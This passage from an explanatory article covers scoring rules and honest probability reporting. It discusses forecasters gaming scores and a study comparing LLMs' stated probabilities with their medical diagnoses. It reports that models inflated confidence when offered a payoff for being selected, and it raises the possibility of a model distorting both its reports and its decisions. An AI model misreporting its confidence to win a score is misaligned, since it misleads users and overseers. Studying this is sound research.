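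Forecasts on one such question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, did start out suspiciously high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters inflated them deliberately. People can learn from their scores which habits raise them without understanding the formula, much as training reinforces a model's high-scoring reports. But some forecasters do work out how to score well. One in the top 1% of another site explained in a comment that an early yes would earn him many points, while a no would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care.

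### What models say and what they decide

A language model can also state a probability that doesn't match the one its decisions imply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) tested this on four medical tasks with models released in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning effort. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to give a diagnosis or defer. Using separate conversations prevents one answer from influencing the other, which is hard to do with people.

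The main test doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. If the model's stated probability reflects everything it takes into account about the patient's condition, adding its diagnosis to that probability should not help predict whether the patient is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the diagnosis did add information, but its practical value varied. Adding the diagnosis lowered the squared error of predictions by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5% to 6% for the other models, and the improvement was clearly above zero in just 8 of the 16 combinations.

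A second test checked whether diagnoses shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on childhood fever. Passing both tests doesn't prove honesty, because a model that is sophisticated enough could distort its reports and decisions in the same way.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be graded with Brier's rule, a squared-error score. The table compares how much this typically changed the models' reports with how much the reports varied when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt.

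| Model | Variation under the ordinary prompt (standard deviation) | Change when the prompt announced the score (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation, so for the first three models the changes are no larger than random variation would produce. Llama's reports changed by much more, but these figures don't show whether they became more accurate.

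Nobody paid the models or adjusted their parameters according to the announced score, so the announcement tested how a model interprets an instruction. The same is true of the prompts that offered a payoff for being selected, which led models to inflate their confidence. A model that ignores an announced Brier score could still learn from one used in a training reward, such as correctness minus squared error.
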